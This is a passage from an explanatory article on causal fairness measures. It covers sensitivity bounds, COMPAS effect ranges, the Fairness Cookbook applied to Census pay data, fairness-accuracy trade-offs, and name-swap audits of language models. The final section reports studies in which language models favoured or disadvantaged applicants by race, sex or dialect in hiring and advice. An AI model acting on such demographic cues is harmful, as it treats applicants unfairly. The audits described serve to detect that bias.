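These tests allow a hidden cause of any strength, which is often unrealistic. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on that strength and calculates the range of effects that remain possible. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) does this for direct, indirect and spurious effects. Its limit, Γ, is at least 1. For an attribute with two values, Γ = 2 roughly means that knowing the hidden factor could at most double or halve the odds that a person belongs to the protected group. When Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding and the range shrinks to a single value, which *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) notes is true of such methods in general.

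An analyst who doesn't know the right limit can raise Γ until the range first includes zero. The evidence for an effect is good if this takes a hidden cause much stronger than any recorded one, and poor if a weak one is enough. Poor evidence for an effect does not show that the effect is absent. Showing that would require the whole range to stay close to zero at every plausible Γ.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example of a range that excludes zero. In a case where sex directly influences the outcome, the lower bound for the harm stayed at or above 0.172 at every strength of confounding analyzed.

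Schröder and colleagues also train predictors to keep the entire range close to zero. In one test on simulated data, the range for the direct effect was 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, 0.05 to 0.06 for one with fairness constraints that assumed no hidden confounding, and 0.00 to 0.01 for theirs. The second predictor's range varied by about 0.05 between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In another test, which used a US survey of inmates, an ordinary predictor predicted much longer prison sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true effects in the survey are unknown, so this test shows how the method behaves but not whether its ranges are correct.

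### Ranges for the COMPAS scores

Rho and colleagues go further by also covering effects that are not identifiable even without hidden confounding, and by letting the data help to choose the diagram. Their method has three steps:

1. An algorithm finds the causal diagrams that fit the data, and the analyst discards those that contradict background knowledge, such as a diagram in which earlier offences cause age.
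2. For each remaining diagram, a second algorithm repeatedly draws a complete model that fits the data, including its hidden factors, and computes the effect in that model.
3. The analyst sorts the results and reports the middle 95%.

Hidden factors could take infinitely many values, but Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of values is enough to reproduce the records and the effect. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges computed for the direct, indirect and spurious effects contained the true values.

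They then applied the method to COMPAS, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table gives the effects on the chance of a high score in percentage points, with the signs adjusted so that the three parts add up to the gap:

| Change | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other races to African-American | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
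| Women to men | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race. But their diagram has no path along which race could influence the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption, and the spurious effect has to equal the whole gap. The narrow range for the spurious effect reflects little more than sampling error in that gap. In Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram for the same data, race may influence the number of earlier offences, so part of the gap could be an indirect effect. *Causal Humility* (2026) describes a related dispute between two causal accounts over whether a variable is a legitimate mediator or a proxy for accumulated disadvantage.

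The range for the indirect effect of sex is so wide that an effect of 15 points fits the data as well as no effect does, so the data don't show whether there is one. The range for the direct effect of age in the table excludes zero, but Rho and colleagues also report two ranges for other versions of this effect that barely include zero. The range for the change from under 30 to over 30 is mostly negative, at −23.5 to 0.1 points, while the range for the whole population is mostly positive, at −0.4 to 9.8 points.

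They also computed ranges for the effect behind counterfactual fairness. For women with at most two earlier offences and a misdemeanour charge, being a man would raise the chance of a high score by 7.9 to 47.4 points. For women with more than two earlier offences and a felony charge, being a man would lower the chance by 2.0 to 40.8 points. If both ranges are right, opposite effects on different women partly cancel out when averaged.

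However, the pay model's twin suggests another explanation. If a woman's number of earlier offences is only weakly related to the number she would have had as a man, women with many offences would usually have had fewer as men, and women with few would usually have had more. Most of the randomly drawn models may have this weak relation. But a model in which every woman with many offences would also have had many as a man may fit the same records, and it need not lower anyone's score. The sampler rarely draws such a model, so a 95% range can leave it out. A range that excludes zero therefore does not prove that every model consistent with the data has an effect.

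## Which measure should an auditor or developer choose?

The choice of measure depends on the question. A court that wants to know whether an employer uses gender needs a different measure from a regulator who wants to know whether men and women end up with equal pay. The table matches four common questions to measures, assuming that the causal diagram is right.

| Question | Measure | What a non-zero value shows | What a zero leaves open |
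|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision use the attribute itself? | Direct effect | The attribute affects the outcome by a route outside the recorded mediators | Opposite effects on different people |
| Do consequences of the attribute carry a gap? | Indirect effect | At least one mediator carries an effect | Mediators that offset each other, or opposite effects on different people |
| Does a background association carry a gap? | Spurious effect | The attribute and the outcome share a cause | Confounders that offset each other |
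| Is the overall result equal? | Total effect (same people, attribute changed) or total variation (actual groups) | The result is unequal | Which routes are at work |

The total effect is the right measure for some purposes, such as checking whether a university has fully compensated applicants for poor schooling. But a total effect of zero is not evidence that the university ignores group membership.

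Any estimate has a margin of error, which matters most when the estimate is near zero. If the 95% confidence interval for a direct effect on pay runs from −$200 to $300 a year, any average effect is probably small. An interval from −$8,000 to $9,000 also contains zero, but the data are then compatible with severe discrimination in either direction.

### The Fairness Cookbook

Plečko and Bareinboim combine the measures for the first three questions in a procedure that they call the Fairness Cookbook, and they provide software for it. The analyst also has to supply a business necessity set, which lists the variables that the decision-maker may use because the task needs them. In the basic version the set can contain the confounders, the mediators, both or neither. The procedure has four steps:

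1. Obtain data on past decisions.
2. Sort the variables into attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome. If a hidden cause links these groups in a way that the standard fairness model rules out, check which effects the data can still determine.
3. Estimate the direct effect among people with the value x0, who are women in the examples here, and its 95% confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero counts as evidence of disparate treatment. If the interval includes zero, repeat the test among people with the same confounders.
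4. Estimate the indirect and spurious effects and their intervals. Test the indirect effect unless the mediators are in the business necessity set, and test the spurious effect unless the confounders are. An interval that excludes zero counts as evidence of disparate impact. If the indirect effect shows nothing overall, repeat that test too among people with the same confounders.

In this procedure, business necessity never excuses a direct effect. At the start-up with the biased executive, the analyst would put performance in the business-necessity set and test only the direct effect of 1, so the indirect effect of −1 could not cancel it out.

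Direct and indirect effects can depend on the order of the changes, so the cookbook averages the results from the two orders. In the earlier example where applying to the sciences helped only men, the direct effect was 35 or 49 points and the indirect effect was 14 or 0. The averages are 42 and 7, which still add up to the total effect of 49. This is a reasonable convention, but it splits the disputed 14 points equally without any argument that an equal split is fair.

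Testing within subgroups matters for a firm like the one that favoured younger men and older women. Plečko and Bareinboim use that firm to compare the measures when their values are known exactly, but an auditor would have to estimate them from a sample. With 100 applicants of each gender, the average direct effect among women is about 3.5 points with a standard error of about 5, so the main test would usually miss it. Among younger applicants, the effect is 20 points with a standard error of about 7, so a test would detect it in most samples.

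An auditor would do better to run the subgroup tests whatever the main test finds. If younger and older men are equally numerous, an overall advantage of 5 points for men could consist of a 25-point advantage for younger men and a 15-point disadvantage for older men. An auditor who stopped at the average would miss that disadvantage. More tests produce more false alarms, though. Twenty tests at the usual 5% level will on average flag one effect even if none exists, so the auditor has to correct for the number of tests.

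Repeating the analysis each year can show which part of a gap is changing. Plečko and Bareinboim simulate a university whose direct bias shrinks by 20% a year from 2010 to 2020, while the advantage of applying to the sciences also changes. The overall gap would combine both changes, but separate estimates let the university see whether its own bias is shrinking.

### A pay gap in US Census data

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the cookbook to 2018 US Census data on government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They treat age, race and nationality as confounders, and marital and family status, education and job details as mediators.

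*Census Dataset Analysis*, a worked example for their software, repeats the calculation on 20,000 records with a gap of $15,054. The table gives both sets of results in dollars a year, with every part for the change from women to men:

| Part of the gap | Original analysis | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9,980 ± 1,049 | 10,891 ± 443 |
| Indirect | 5,126 ± 778 | 5,190 ± 342 |
| Spurious | −1,675 ± 955 | −1,027 ± 435 |
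| Sum | 13,431 | 15,054 |

The 2022 preprint mislabels the indirect effect as a second direct effect and describes it as evidence of disparate treatment. Plečko and Bareinboim corrected both errors in February 2023. The sign of the spurious effect is also confusing because the text defines x0 as women. Under that definition, their formula would add $1,675 to the gap, and the parts would total $16,781, far above $14,000. The code for the worked example instead sets x0 to men, and its three parts add up exactly, so the spurious effect makes the gap smaller.

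The code starts from men, so its figures describe what would happen to men. If employers treated them as women but their education, jobs and family circumstances stayed the same, they would earn $10,891 less. If those mediators also changed to what they would have been had the men been women, the men would lose another $5,190. They would then earn $1,027 less than actual women do, because the women's mix of ages, races and nationalities is associated with slightly higher pay.

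In Plečko and Bareinboim's account, the analyst decides that differences due to age, race and nationality are acceptable, so she does not test the spurious effect. She tests the direct and indirect effects and finds evidence of both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

The evidence of disparate treatment is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. The mediators include hours, weeks worked, occupation and industry, but not years of experience or career breaks, so any effect of gender on pay through experience or breaks counts as direct. The $10,000 estimate is a good reason to investigate how these employers set pay, but it does not prove that they pay women less for being women.

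The indirect effect has the opposite problem of combining too much. An employer has a strong case for paying more to people who work longer hours and a weak one for paying more to people who are married. With the basic cookbook, an analyst has to put both variables in the business necessity set or leave both out. In the 2024 version, Plečko and Bareinboim split indirect and spurious effects by variable, so an analyst can permit some mediators and not others. The split also helps reveal mediators whose effects offset each other, such as performance and experience at the firm that paid for both.

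### How much of a permitted effect may remain?

An auditor who accepts a route as necessary still has to decide how large its effect may be. A firm allowed to base pay on qualifications could exaggerate their value and widen the gap between men and women. Under causal predictive parity, a rule proposed by Plečko and Bareinboim, a forbidden effect must be zero and a permitted effect must be as large in the predictions as in the real outcome.

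In one example, a company starts to set salaries with an AI system, and male employees sue because their pay has fallen. The court forbids any direct effect of gender but lets the company pay for qualifications, provided that gender's indirect effect stays the same as under the old salaries.

The start-up would be in this position if it replaced the executive with an algorithm. The direct effect would fall from 1 to 0 and the indirect effect would stay at −1, so men would earn 1 less than women on average. Men would have no valid complaint under the rule. But if the algorithm doubled the weight on performance, the indirect effect would be −2, and men would have a valid complaint.

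The rule's main limitation is that it uses the old outcome as the standard for permitted routes. If an employer had long overvalued a degree because few women held it, an algorithm could overvalue the degree by the same amount and still comply.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a distinction between weak and strong business necessity, which applies when someone turns scores into decisions. Suppose every man has a predicted chance of success of 51% and every woman 49%. A firm that hires everyone above 50% turns a 2-point gap in scores into a 100-point gap in hiring. Weak business necessity permits the gap in scores but not what the cut-off adds to it, while strong business necessity permits both. An auditor who examines only the scores would miss this difference.

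### Training with a separate limit on each effect

A developer can build the same choices into training by constraining each effect separately, as in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*. The developer looks for the predictor f with the smallest error that satisfies

$$
\text{effect}_k(f) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if route } k \text{ is forbidden}\\
\text{effect}_k(Y) & \text{if route } k \text{ is permitted}
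\end{cases}
$$

where k stands for the direct, indirect or spurious route. In practice, the training procedure adds a penalty to the prediction error for each departure from these targets.

The pay model shows what this costs. Its salaries are Y = X + W + U_Y, and the random parts of performance and salary each have a variance of 1. Half of the employees are men. The table gives the best predictor of each kind:

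| Predictor of salary | Direct | Indirect | Total | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + W | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| W + ½ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1.25 |
| X − ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first predictor copies the executive's formula. It is the most accurate and already satisfies counterfactual fairness, so a developer who constrained only the total effect would choose it and keep the bias. Removing the direct effect raises the error from 1 to 1.25. Removing the indirect effect as well raises it to 2, because the predictor can no longer use performance.

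The increase in error attributed to each effect depends on the order in which the developer removes them. In the pay model, removing the direct effect first raises the error by 0.25, but removing it after the indirect effect lowers the error from 2.25 to 2. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* averages over the possible orders, a method economists call the Shapley value. On average, removing the direct effect doesn't change the error, and removing the indirect effect raises it by 1.

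The paper also divides the reduction in the group gap by the loss of accuracy, to show which constraint narrows the gap most per unit of accuracy lost. This ratio can mislead when effects offset each other. Removing the bias at the start-up creates a gap, so a developer who ranked the constraints by how much they narrowed the gap would leave the bias in place.

The accuracy loss figures are more useful for deciding what a task needs. If a bank claims that it cannot assess loans without some variable, a court can ask how much less accurate the bank's predictions would be without it. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* notes that losses of accuracy have supported business necessity arguments in some rulings of the European Court of Justice. On the COMPAS data, removing the direct effect of race left accuracy almost unchanged, so an argument that the task needs that effect would fail.

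### Do causal constraints make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or a path-specific version of it is almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning there is another available policy that every decision-maker in a large class would prefer.

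Their example is a university with a limited number of places, which sees only each applicant's race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant with the record x is

$$
u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot [\text{applicant belongs to the under-represented group}],
$$

where the bracket is 1 or 0. The weight λ says how much a decision-maker cares about diversity, and it can be any number from zero upwards. Everyone in this class agrees that, within a group, an applicant who is more likely to graduate is a better choice. An efficient policy must therefore have a single cut-off for each group, although the two cut-offs may differ. Causal fairness constraints usually force the university to depart from this pattern.

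Counterfactual fairness can have an extreme result here, which is that the university has to admit people by lottery. Suppose scores are either high or low, and anyone might have had either score if they had belonged to the other group. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Find the applicants with the best chance of admission. Say that they are the high scorers in group A.
2. Their chance must equal the average chance of the people they might have been in group B. Nobody in B has a better chance than they do, so the average can be that high only if high and low scorers in B all have the same best chance.
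3. The low scorers in A must also have the average chance of the people they might have been in B. Everyone in B has the best chance, so they have it too.

A lottery can produce fewer graduates than a policy that admits more minority students. Suppose 100 people from the majority and 100 from the minority apply to a university with 100 places. The majority has 60 high scorers and the minority has 40. High scorers have a 90% chance of graduating and low scorers 50%. A lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and about 70 of the 100 students graduate. If the university instead admits 49 high scorers from the majority, all 40 from the minority and 11 low scorers from the minority, about 86 graduate, and the class has 51 minority students instead of about 50.

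Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants. Counterfactual fairness and a rule against effects through the test score each led to a lottery. If the university also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

The result has exceptions, such as when belonging to a group lowers every member's score by the same amount. In the earlier university example, where that amount was 10 points, setting the groups' cut-offs 10 points apart satisfies counterfactual fairness without a lottery. The general theorem excludes this case because it assumes that a person's prospects in one group do not fully determine their prospects in the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact shifts to be rare, which seems right for schooling.

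The theorem also requires the constraint to hold separately for at least two sets of people with different recorded features, so it does not cover a constraint on a single average, such as a natural direct effect of zero across all applicants. Constraining only the average leaves the university more freedom but allows opposite effects on different people.

Plečko and Bareinboim mention the result in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* and do not dispute it. They also conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict, and they report how much each fairness constraint reduces accuracy so that people can decide which constraints are worth imposing.

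Another reply is that the decision-makers in the theorem care about graduation and diversity but not about how the university treats an applicant, so a fair procedure has no value to them in itself. Someone who thinks employers should ignore sex, even when using it would improve every other result, will reject that list of goals. A further reply is that the better alternatives may be unlawful, because they typically set a different cut-off for each racial group, which US universities can no longer do.

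The objection applies most strongly to using counterfactual fairness to design decisions about scarce places. It applies much less to measuring effects in past decisions, because an audit does not require anyone to adopt a lottery.

### Name swaps in audits of language models

Many audits of language models use a method that economists first used on employers. The auditor gives the model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the applicant's name, and compares the answers. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests ChatGPT's hiring judgements this way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 Black-White pairs of résumés for each model, and 48,048 male-female pairs.

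A name swap is good evidence only about the direct effect of the name on these résumés with these prompts. It cannot detect an effect that reaches the model through the rest of the résumé.

Suppose a model ignores names but recommends 60% of applicants without a career break and 40% of those with one. If 30% of women and 10% of men have had a break, it recommends 54% of women and 58% of men. Swapping the names on applications has zero effect on its recommendations. If the model also responded to women's names by raising their recommendation rate by 4 percentage points, the overall rates would be equal, but a name swap would show a bias in favour of women. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and these compare selection rates between groups. A model could therefore pass a name-swap audit and do worse on one that compares selection rates, or the reverse.

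A recent study illustrates why a null result supports only a narrow conclusion. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). But whether they asked for ratings or rankings had an effect comparable in size to the demographic effects. One possible reason is that a model can give two applicants the same rating but has to put one of them first in a ranking.

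The correction for multiple tests also limits what the null result shows. With the simplest correction for 36 tests, an effect counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0014. This reduces false positives but makes small effects easy to miss.

Other audits have found clear differences, though not always in the same direction. The pain-management paper describes one with over 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. In another, with 42 prompt templates, models gave the least advantageous advice to Black women.

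Opposite biases can also cancel out within a single audit. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements. Some models favoured non-White candidates when the wording was inclusive, but non-White candidates were at a disadvantage when the wording was about cultural fit. An average over both kinds of advertisement, or over several models, could be close to zero, like the average over younger and older applicants at the start-up. Auditors should therefore report results separately for each model and each type of advertisement.

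Paired résumés also let an auditor detect effects that cancel out in the average. Suppose that in 1,200 of the 24,024 pairs only the White applicant gets a callback, and in another 1,200 only the Black applicant does. The gap in callback rates is zero, yet the two applicants get different decisions in 10% of pairs. Some of these differences may be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor can measure how often that happens by submitting each résumé twice with the same name. If the answers then differ in only 2% of pairs, the name matters in many individual cases even though neither group gains on average.

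Removing names does not solve the problem either. The pain-management paper cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and a study of nine open-weight models in which the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity. An auditor can test for dialect effects by rewriting the same answers in two dialects. Career history needs a different approach, because a career break is a real difference between applicants and someone has to decide whether the job justifies counting it. This approach requires a realistic pool of applicants, an estimate of the indirect effect for each part of the résumé, and a business necessity set.
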